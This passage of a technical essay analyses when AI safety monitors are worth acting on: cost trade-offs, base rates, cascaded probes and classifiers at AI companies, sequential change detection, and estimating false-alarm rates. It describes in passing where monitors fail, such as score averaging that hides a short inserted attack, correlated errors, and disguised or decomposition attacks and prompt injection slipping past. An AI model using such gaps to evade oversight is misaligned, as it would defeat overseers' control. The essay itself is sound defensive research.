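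A monitor with a higher curve may sometimes be no more useful than one with a lower curve. Ulvila and Gaffney compare the Columbia-like detector with a second one whose curve is lower everywhere. With $C$ at 500, the better detector's advantage per session peaks at 0.42 times the cost of a false alarm, when 0.42% of sessions are intrusions. When more than 0.71% are intrusions, the advantage is zero, because the administrator should respond to every session whichever detector is used.

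If the curves cross, each monitor is better for some overseers. In Gu and colleagues' comparison at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one detector has a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the other has rates of 0.7 and 0.1%. The first has the higher detection capability, but if each investigation costs $50, it is the better choice only when a missed case costs more than about $17,000. If a missed case costs $10,000, acting on the first detector's alarms would cost more than it saved, so that detector is worth nothing, while the second is worth about $20,000 per million sessions.

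A monitor that is better in Blackwell's sense always supplies at least as many bits. But a monitor can supply more bits without being better in that sense, as these two detectors show. Comparing bits can therefore identify the better monitor for every overseer only when the ROC curves don't cross, and in that case the curves alone are enough to identify it.

### The dispute over costs

Ulvila and Gaffney first proposed their expected-cost method in 2001. Gu and colleagues developed detection capability partly in response, objecting that costs in security are subjective because good risk models are rarely available. Two people who disagree about the cost of an intrusion may therefore rank the same two detectors differently, and no fact about the detectors can settle which ranking is right.

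Gu and colleagues also pointed out that expected cost stops depending on the detector if $C$ is very small or very large. This isn't a fault in the method, because in those ranges the best decision is the same with any of the detectors. They also set the upper limit too low, at $1/p$. Their own formula gives $1/(p(1-d))$, which is ten times higher for the running monitor. By their limit, the monitor would stop mattering at a loss of about $5 million, which is where it is worth the most.

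Their objection to a constant cost ratio is stronger. A single figure of $50 per investigation leaves out how the cost of one more false alarm depends on how many there have already been. The first few in a day take up an analyst's spare time, while the thousandth may mean that nobody looks at the next real alarm.

Detection capability is also a useful measure for a developer who publishes a monitor for many companies. The developer can't know how much harm a case would do to each company, but may still need one number to choose between versions of the monitor.

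Ulvila and Gaffney have the better argument for a company that uses a monitor. They acknowledge that companies are reluctant to share their costs, but suggest that each company can estimate its own. The cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation. The cost of a missed intrusion includes the damage done before someone discovers it and the work of restoring the system. Surveys of computer crime can provide a first range, which the company should refine from its own records, much as it would when estimating the cost of a software project.

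A rough estimate of the loss from a case is often enough to decide how to use a monitor. In the running example, the right policy is to act on alarms and do nothing when the monitor is silent, for any loss between $5,600 and $50 million. Two managers who estimated the loss at $20,000 and $20 million could therefore agree on how to use the monitor, even though they would disagree about how much to pay for it.

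A company that relies on detection capability also puts a price on missed cases, if only implicitly. To catch the tenth case, the running monitor raises almost another 1,800 false alarms, which cost about $90,000 to investigate at $50 each. Nobody chose that figure, and it has no connection with the harm a missed case would cause.

The implied weight of a miss relative to a false alarm also varies from one monitor to another. Gu and colleagues used detection capability to set the Columbia detector's threshold, and their choice would minimise expected loss if a missed intrusion were about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed a ratio of 500 in their example. The difference hardly matters for this detector, because its fitted ROC curve has almost levelled off in this range. Changing the ratio from 60 to 500 would raise the optimal false-alarm rate from about 0.0003 to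 0.0004 and the detection rate by about a percentage point. On a curve that was still rising, the two ratios could lead to very different thresholds.

Gu and colleagues suggest a weighted version of their measure, so that the operator of a military network, for example, could count missed attacks more heavily. Choosing the weights requires the subjective judgement that the measure was meant to avoid.

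### Catastrophic losses

Ulvila and Gaffney's method is hardest to apply when the loss is catastrophic and nobody knows its size. They mention an intruder controlling a critical system as it launches a missile or shuts down a power grid. Their calculations use a single estimate for each cost, and they expect a range of possible costs to give similar results because only the expected cost matters.

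But the expected cost may depend almost entirely on the least likely possibility. Suppose an overseer believes a case would probably cost $1 million, but has a 1% chance of costing $10 billion. The average is about $101 million, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. This is above the $50 million limit, so the overseer should investigate every session if possible. If the chance were 0.1%, the average would be about $11 million, and it would be best to investigate only the alarms. The overseer could not determine from any data which of these probabilities is right.

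*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* offers a way to work with probabilities that have no objective basis. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat such a probability as the odds that the final decision should be consistent with, in the view of the person responsible for it, and advise checking it against imagined results. In their example, someone bets 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win an election. A distribution fitted to this person's opinions implies that the odds should still be 6 to 4 in the Democrats' favour after a poll in which only 45 of 100 voters support them. If that seems wrong to the bettor, two of the bettor's judgements conflict and one must be revised.

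An overseer can check an assumed loss in the same way. If the loss is $1 million per case and each investigation costs $50, the company should be willing to investigate 20,000 sessions to find one more case. If the managers find this excessive, they either don't believe the $1 million figure or have underestimated the cost of investigating. If they would pay for a million investigations to find one more case, they actually put the loss at $50 million or more.

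For catastrophic behaviour, then, the company can decide to act on every alarm without knowing the exact loss. But it can't decide this way how many sessions without an alarm to examine, or whether to run agents with such dangerous access at all. If it can neither examine every session nor accept the loss from the cases its monitor misses, removing the access may be the only reasonable choice.

### Monitors that stop robots

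Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when someone acts on a monitor's alarms. The first, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), tested monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm is about to fail at a task. One of two AI models controlled the arm from camera images and written instructions.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 1,562 attempts by a simulated robot at various tasks. They saved the complete simulation state every 8 or 10 steps, which let them return to a saved point and try something else. From 10,083 of these points they ran 128,340 continuations, in which the robot either carried on as before or first performed a short recovery routine, such as releasing the object and drawing back.

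They calculated the result of a third response, stopping the attempt and starting again, from the records of the original runs. One reset costs 1 unit, and a typical successful attempt takes time worth 0.1 units. The benefit of stopping a failing attempt early is the time saved, and the cost of a false alarm is a reset plus the cost of completing the task from the start. Stopping on alarms is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate is below:

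$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d \times \text{time saved per detected failure}}{\text{extra cost per false alarm}}$$

This is the same comparison as in the running example, solved for the false-alarm rate.

One monitor raises an alarm when the robot arm has hardly moved for some time. With the first robot model on a difficult set of tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 88% of these failures. It detected them at step 133 of 220 on average, so stopping the attempt saved only 0.09 units per detected failure. Each false alarm cost 1.24 units, about 14 times as much. Stopping at every alarm would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. As a result, it added 0.08 units per completed task to the 0.30 that the task cost without intervention.

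At these rates, about 66% of the robot monitor's alarms were true. The running monitor's precision is below 1%, yet it is worth $8.95 a session when a case costs $1,000,000. The less precise monitor is more useful because an investigation costs a tiny fraction of the loss it may avert, while a robot reset takes far more time than it saves. With this model, even an ideal robot monitor that detected every failure immediately would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were no more than 3.3%.

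Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared decision value with the usual ways of choosing a monitor. They applied five measures of detection and timing, including three versions of the AUROC, to 15 combinations of a real monitor and a set of test runs. The monitor passed 61 of these 75 checks, but in none of the 15 combinations did using it lead to a lower loss than never intervening.

A monitor that failed this standard was not necessarily harmful, because passing required its 95% confidence interval to exclude the cost of never intervening. The 15 combinations also overlap too much to count as separate tests. The detection measures were easy to satisfy because every failed attempt in the study ran out of time. A score that only counted an attempt's steps reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC of the monitor that checks for a stationary arm fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the comparison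 covered only an early part of each attempt.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tried choosing each threshold to minimise losses. In five of eight cases, the monitor then never raised an alarm on new runs. This agrees with the theory that an operator should ignore an alarm that isn't worth acting on. The losses they measured came from acting on the alarms, and an operator free to ignore them would have lost nothing.

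When the robot responded to the same alarms with the recovery routine instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, though still not reliably below the cost of never intervening. Monitors also did better where failures were more common. A monitor that reads the robot model's internal activations reduced costs in three of six tests with deliberately weakened robots. The largest reduction was 0.04 units per task, in a test where 34% of attempts failed.

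A failed attempt in this study wastes a little time and damages nothing. If the robot could injure someone, stopping it would prevent a much greater loss, so a proportionally higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable. The results are therefore good evidence against choosing monitors by AUROC, but they don't suggest that monitors for dangerous behaviour are useless.

### Supervisors that correct an agent

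In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how much damage a language model can prevent by supervising another. The supervised agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock records for a simulated online shop. They made unintentional mistakes, such as overlooking a memo that changed a delivery date. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, without seeing how the run would end.

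Five supervisors each watched the same 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the intervention, then let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The supervisor's effect is the difference between the two success rates, so failures that the agent would have corrected anyway don't count in the supervisor's favour. They also deducted 5 percentage points for every intervention to account for the interruption.

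| Supervisor | Interventions in 62 failing runs | Interventions in 25 succeeding runs | Effect in failing runs (points) | Net effect over all runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | +45.5 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | +43.5 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | +35.5 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | +32.9 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | +30.6 | +18.1 |

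DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in the same number of failing runs and the same number of succeeding runs. Based only on which runs they flagged, they therefore have the same detection rate, false-alarm rate and number of bits. But DeepSeek's interventions had a net effect about 50% larger, because it chose better moments and better actions. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, such as an order or a document, so the agent could still make its mistake later.

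GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at diagnosing failures afterwards than at supervising live. When it was shown a whole run and told that the run had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points live. None of the other three supervisors that took both tests showed a clear difference. A company that chose its live monitor by testing how well models diagnose past incidents could therefore end up with a poor one.

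The supervisors did well partly because their false alarms were almost harmless. The agent usually still completed its task after an unnecessary intervention, so the only loss was the 5-point penalty Canale and Soulis had chosen. A prevented failure was worth many times that, the reverse of the situation with the robots.

Failures were also common, occurring in 71% of runs. If an unnecessary intervention lowers the success rate by exactly 5 percentage points, the failure rate at which a supervisor breaks even ranges from 0.65% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 5.4% for GPT-6 Luna. These figures are rough because they depend on a handful of false alarms in 25 runs. But if only 10 runs in a million were heading for failure, Claude Haiku 5.5 would, at its measured false-alarm rate, interrupt about 40,000 successful runs. It would lose 2,000 completed tasks and rescue three or four failing runs. That would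 be worthwhile only if one failure did as much harm as several hundred completed tasks do good.

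## How much is gained by combining monitors or repeated observations?

Most of the running monitor's alarms are false because a likelihood ratio of 900 is too low for behaviour that occurs in 1 session in 100,000. A second monitor or further steps of the same session can add evidence, but how much they add depends on whether their errors occur in the same sessions.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

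Suppose that a second monitor also has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and that both monitors raise an alarm on the same session. If their errors are independent, the overseer can multiply the prior odds by both likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 900 \times 900 \approx 8.1$$

Odds of 8.1 to 1 are a probability of 89%, compared with 0.9% after one alarm. These are the average counts for the million sessions:

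| | Target behaviour present | Target behaviour absent | Probability of target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Only one raises an alarm | 1.8 | 1,998 | 0.09% |
| Neither raises an alarm | 0.1 | 997,991 | 0.00001% |

Adding the second monitor raises detection capability from 0.47 to 0.85. The overseer can then investigate only the sessions where both monitors raise an alarm, which finds 8.1 cases with one false alarm, or every session with at least one alarm, which finds 9.9 cases with about 2,000 false alarms.

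Multiplying is correct only if the monitors are conditionally independent, which means that:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \mid T) = P(A_1 \mid T)\,P(A_2 \mid T)$$

The same must hold for sessions without the target behaviour. The two monitors' alarms will still be correlated across all sessions, because both respond to the target behaviour, but the condition requires that nothing else makes them coincide.

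Even a slight correlation between the monitors' false alarms greatly reduces the precision of a double alarm. A phi correlation of 0.01 raises the number of harmless sessions with two alarms from 1 under independence to 11, and lowers precision from 89% to 42%. With a correlation of 0.1, there are about 100 such sessions and precision is 7%.

### Why monitors share mistakes

Two monitors that read the same transcript can be misled by the same behaviour. For example, an authorised security test involves searching for passwords and probing servers, so any monitor that looks for these actions will tend to flag it.

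Shared training has a similar effect. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that models with similar training data or architectures tend to have correlated errors, and represents each model's error as a combination of a factor shared by all models and noise specific to that model. If both are normally distributed, the earlier table for normal variables applies. With a correlation of 0.5 between the monitors' scores on harmless sessions, the second monitor would repeat 5.4% of the first one's false alarms, compared with 0.1% if the scores were independent, and the precision of a double alarm would be about 13%. With a correlation of 0.9, it would repeat 44% of them, and precision would be about 2%.

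Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models even after accounting for those similarities. Combining two of the best models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that their errors are independent.

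This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors, because two monitors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. The relevant measure for monitors is how often they are wrong about the same session. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found that two models' average errors on a question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

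In the same experiment, a model's repeated answers to a question were almost uncorrelated once its average error on that question was subtracted. Averaging the answers therefore reduces the random variation but leaves the average error, which every answer shares. A monitor that averages several readings of a transcript, like the one Pramod and colleagues used, gets a steadier score but keeps its systematic mistakes.

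*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for votes. If each of $N$ voters is right with probability $c$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the share of correct votes is:

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The variance of a single vote divided by the variance of the group's average vote gives the number of independent voters the group is equivalent to. If the correlation between voters is 0.5, ten voters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more voters never raises that number above two.

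A majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated errors explain part of the shortfall, but a simple vote also gives the weakest models the same weight as the best.

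### A second monitor for the alarms

Running two good monitors on every session is expensive. A two-stage filter costs less because the second monitor examines only the sessions that the first one flags.

Suppose the second monitor has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It reads only the 1,009 sessions that the first monitor flagged out of a million, and on average it passes on 8.1 of the 9 true alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and the overall detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Because the second monitor reads only about 0.1% of sessions, it can cost almost 1,000 times as much per session as the first before the total cost doubles.

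But the false-alarm rate of 0.01 comes from ordinary harmless sessions, and the second monitor checks only sessions the first one flagged. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, for example, flagged difficult harmless sessions more than three times as often as ordinary ones. If the second monitor also flags 20% of the first one's false alarms, 200 of them remain and precision is only 4%. A company can measure this share by having people label a sample of the first monitor's false alarms, which are plentiful.

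Using a second monitor as a filter can make decisions worse even when the two monitors' errors are independent. The filter cuts investigations from 1,009 to 18, which saves about $50,000 at $50 each, but it discards 0.9 of a case on average. If reviewers could have investigated every alarm, the filter is worthwhile only when missing a case costs less than about $55,000. If missing a case costs more, the company should use the second monitor to decide which alarms to read first, and keep reading the rest for as long as the budget allows.

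A filter also makes it practical to lower the first monitor's threshold, because a false alarm from that monitor only triggers one run of the second. At the earlier example's lower threshold (a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01), the second monitor would run on about 10,000 sessions. The filter would then find 8.6 cases instead of 8.1, with 100 false alarms instead of 10.

### Cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

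AI companies call such filters cascades and set the first stage to pass far more than 0.1% of traffic to the next. Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to detect requests for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the earlier one, a small language model screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a model three times as expensive. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total cost, so there was little left to save on the second stage.

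They then replaced the small model with a probe. By their estimate, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. The probe escalated 5.5% of production traffic. The table compares this system with its predecessors:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
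|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Costs clearly fell, but not only because of the cascades. A more efficient second-stage model alone cut them threefold. The evidence that the probe cascade also detects more is weaker. At the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These figures also come from people trying to evade the system, so they don't measure how often it detects ordinary misuse.

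For escalated exchanges, the cascade's final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the larger model's. Adding log-odds is the logarithmic form of multiplying likelihood ratios, so a very high score from the probe can outweigh a low one from the larger model. A filter that requires two separate alarms ignores how high each score was.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a language-model classifier complement each other better than two language-model classifiers do. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the classifier's than a second classifier's scores did, and the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. All three monitors had been trained on similar data, so the advantage probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attempts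 to extract harmful information, which is evidence about whether the monitors miss the same attacks. The precision of a cascade for rare behaviour depends mainly on whether the monitors raise the same false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues used a different rule for cyber attacks. Their probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to classify them. Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and combining the two this way could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so the ranking of these methods is uncertain.

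Their measure of error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses. The separate rates show what the two parts of the cascade contribute:

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
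| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Combining Flash and the probe is useful because Flash is better on disguised attacks and the probe is better on harmless security questions. But if only 10 in a million prompts were attacks, Flash's 0.3% false-alarm rate would still produce 3,000 false alarms. If the probe can also flag prompts by itself, nothing checks its most confident false alarms. For very rare behaviour, it is safer to send the prompts it flags most confidently to the second stage too.

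### Accumulating evidence over a session

A monitor can also combine weak evidence from many steps of one session. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a way to do this, the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the test adds the logarithm of that observation's likelihood ratio to a running total. It raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, clears the session if it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise continues to the next observation.

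The limits follow from the error rates one wants. To match the running monitor's rates, the upper limit is $\log_2(0.9/0.001)$, or 9.8 bits, and the lower limit is $\log_2(0.1/0.999)$, or −3.3 bits. These are the amounts of evidence in the running monitor's alarm and silence. In a session with the target behaviour, the test therefore ends with an average of 8.5 bits. Each step adds on average the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two kinds of step, which gives:

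$$\text{expected number of steps} \approx \frac{\text{required evidence}}{\text{divergence per step}}$$

Suppose 30% of steps look suspicious in a session with the target behaviour, and 10% in a harmless one. A suspicious step then has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and the divergence is 0.22 bits per step. If the steps are independent, the test needs an average of about 38 steps to reach a decision in a session with the target behaviour and about 20 in a harmless one. A sign that is useless as an alarm on its own can therefore match the running monitor if it keeps recurring.

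Wald's test assumes that the session is bad from the start or not at all. If an agent behaves well for 100 steps and then begins to steal data, the early steps count in its favour. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$C_n = \max\{C_{n-1} + \ell_n,\ 0\}$$

Here $C_n$ is the total after step $n$, and $\ell_n$ is the logarithm of that step's likelihood ratio. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it. The total therefore stays near zero until the behaviour begins, then climbs.

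According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), Lorden found the shortest achievable delay in 1971, and Moustakides and Ritov later showed that CUSUM is optimal by his standard. If false alarms must be at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average, the minimum delay is about $\log\gamma$ divided by the divergence per step. For sessions of 200 steps and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per session, $\gamma$ is about 200,000, so the monitor needs 17.6 bits of evidence. The signs in the example provide this about 80 steps after the behaviour begins. The delay is longer than with Wald's test because the monitor has to guard against a false start at every step.

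Real monitors can fall far short of this limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how quickly detectors flag the start of a language model's hallucination. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens, but the best detectors caught less than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. The minimum is doubtful, because Itkin calculated it using a normal distribution and elsewhere calls that the wrong model for these data.

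Most of the improvement in his experiment came from judging each token better. A simple detector that looked at tokens one at a time took 31 tokens. A more flexible one, still without accumulation, took 18, so accumulation accounted for only about a quarter of the total reduction. The experiment also allowed a very high rate of false alarms. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so a detector at this setting would average more than one false alarm per honest answer.

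### When the steps are not independent

The steps in an agent's session are usually related. *E-valuator* (2025) builds a sequential test from the scores of any model that checks an agent's steps, and warns that these scores are generally not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Dependence between observations limits how much a monitor can gain from more of them. Suppose that 1 harmless session in 1,000 is an authorised security test that shows suspicious signs as often as a real theft. However long the monitor watches, it can't tell the two apart, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000. In the million sessions, precision couldn't exceed about 1%. A statistical test that wrongly treats the steps as independent would still find overwhelming evidence of theft in every one of the authorised security tests.

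Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use a test that doesn't need independence. At each step, a set of simple rules gives a yes or a no, for instance a yes when an agent repeats an action and the tool fails again. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by:

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $X_t$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, $p_0$ is a reference rate of yes answers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the chance of a yes is $p_0$ given everything that has happened so far, the multiplier averages 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. The monitor therefore stops the agent when the evidence reaches 100.

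The guarantee also allows for a share of good runs in which the rules return yes more often than the reference rate, and adds this share to the 1%. Chen and colleagues set the share at 10% during training. Requiring more evidence reduces only the 1%, so good runs that persistently look bad again limit what the test can do.

The method was tested on a small coding agent that tried to fix real software bugs, using 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. The learned rules returned yes very often, and the reference rate was 0.78. At the chosen bet size, a yes raises the evidence by 6.5% and a no lowers it by 23%. The evidence therefore takes 73 steps to reach 100 even if every step returns a yes, and about 150 steps if 90% of them do.

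In the evaluation, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, which saved 34% of the tokens. The saving per solved task was only about 24%, because three successes were lost. The monitor is useful for saving tokens, but a stop is weak evidence that a run was failing. The detection rate was 30% and the false-alarm rate 14%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. About 91% of stops were correct because 82% of the runs were failing anyway. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With 3 errors in 22 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

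At these rates, the monitor would stop about 136,000 harmless sessions in the million and catch 3 of the 10 cases. Raising the evidence threshold from 100 to 1,000 would take only 50% more steps. But showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 good runs persistently looks bad would require thousands of good runs, and Chen and colleagues had 34.

### A single decisive act

Combining repeated observations helps when the behaviour leaves many traces, as when an agent spends hours probing a network. It helps little when the harm consists of one act, such as sending a single email containing stolen passwords, because the other 199 steps of a 200-step session may be completely ordinary.

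Wald's test can then do worse than a monitor that scores each step separately. In the example above, it clears an ordinary-looking session after about 20 steps and stops monitoring, so it would miss an email sent at step 150. CUSUM continues monitoring, but a single step can reach its 17.6-bit limit on its own only if that step has a likelihood ratio of at least about 200,000.

Averaging over a long input hides a short attack in the same way. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long prompts, most of them harmless code, with an attack inserted in some. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks. Their selected probe, which used the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed no attacks and flagged 44% of the harmless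 prompts.

A decisive act may still have preparations that a monitor can detect, such as searching for the password file. If it has none, adding a second monitor to the same step is more useful than monitoring more steps. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per action raises about 181,000 false alarms in the million sessions. Suppose a second monitor, with the same error rates but independent errors, must also flag the same action. About 200 false alarms then remain alongside 8.1 true ones, and precision rises from 0.005% to 4%.

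## How can error rates and frequency be estimated from so few cases?

The calculations so far have treated the monitor's error rates and the base rate as known. A company has to estimate them, and it has few or no real cases of rare behaviour to work from. The false-alarm rate is the easiest to estimate because harmless sessions are plentiful.

### The false-alarm rate

Before deployment, a developer can run the monitor on harmless sessions and count the alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarm in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-f)^n$, or about $e^{-fn}$. This drops to 5% when $fn$ is about 3. A test without a single false alarm therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that:

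$$f < \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, zero false alarms in 30,000 harmless sessions show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. At the running example's base rate, precision could still be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To show that at least half the alarms would be true, the developer would need about 330,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

The rule assumes that sessions are independent. Suppose the 30,000 sessions are 100 runs of each of 300 tasks, and whether the monitor raises a false alarm depends almost entirely on the task. The developer then effectively has 300 observations, so the limit is 1 in 100.

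After deployment, the company can estimate the false-alarm rate without labelling anything. Nearly all alarms on rare behaviour are false, so the share of sessions with an alarm is close to the false-alarm rate. The 1,009 alarms in the million sessions determine the rate to within about 6%. The estimate holds only while the agents keep doing the same mix of work.

### Which test results are useful

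Accuracy and F1 give false alarms too little weight when the test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions. In the earlier example, lowering the monitor's threshold gave it a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. On a balanced test set, this raises accuracy from 95% to 97% and F1 from 0.95 to 0.97. The lower threshold therefore looks better on both scores, as it would on phi, but in the million sessions it raises about 18,000 more false alarms for each extra case it finds.

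The AUROC barely reflects how a monitor performs at low false-alarm rates. The part of the ROC curve with a false-alarm rate below 0.001 contributes at most 0.001 to the area. Two monitors could have AUROCs less than 0.001 apart even if one detects 90% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and the other detects none.

The detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate is more useful because the false-alarm rate corresponds to a review budget. Developers should report detection at several false-alarm rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, going as low as their number of harmless sessions allows.

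The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues released in October 2026 reports results in this form, with a limit of 10%. It has about 6,200 transcripts and two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one by one. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The table shows three monitors that all use the same language model, Gemma 4:

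| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Decomposition: detection rate | Injection: AUROC | Injection: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message; its action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| The whole conversation; the intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | Can't meet the limit |
| The whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

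Monitors with similar AUROCs can have quite different detection rates. A fourth monitor had an AUROC of 0.911 on decomposition attacks, almost the same as the 0.904 in the table, but it detected 94% of them instead of 78%.

The monitor that judges the intent of the tasks can't meet the limit on injections because it gives 63% of harmless transcripts its highest score. Pramod and colleagues call this share the saturation floor. The harmless transcripts in this part of the benchmark contain an attacker's instruction that the agent refuses to follow, and the monitor reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent obeys it. A company can measure this floor on its own harmless sessions before deciding to use a monitor.

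The benchmark is too small to show whether any of these monitors would be usable for rare behaviour. It measures false alarms on about 525 harmless transcripts for decomposition and 850 for injection. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on these transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.6% for decomposition or 0.35% for injection, by the rule of three (95% confidence).

The 10% limit also applies only to the benchmark's ordinary harmless transcripts. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the decomposition attacks in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A company whose agents often receive and refuse harmful requests would see far more false alarms than the main results suggest.

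Some of the detections are also doubtful. On decomposition attacks, monitors that judge actions raised their first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. Most of the other first alarms came before the agent had committed to anything harmful, but they still count towards the detection rates in the table.

### Detection rates from synthetic cases

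Real cases of rare behaviour are too few to measure a monitor's detection rate precisely. If a monitor caught 9 of 10 real cases, its true detection rate could be from 55% to almost 100%. Companies therefore construct synthetic cases. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 of these, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%, but only for synthetic cases, and real ones may be harder to detect.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, assesses what AI companies have published about such tests. In offline monitoring, monitors and then people review an agent's transcript after the agent has acted. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about their offline monitoring, and concluded that outsiders couldn't judge from it how well either system works.

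Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged attacks before anyone sees them. These filters greatly affect what reviewers see, since people at Anthropic review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

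OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose half of all cases are obvious, and the monitor catches all of these but only 20% of the subtle ones. If employees report only obvious cases, the company will measure a detection rate of 100% when the true rate is 60%.

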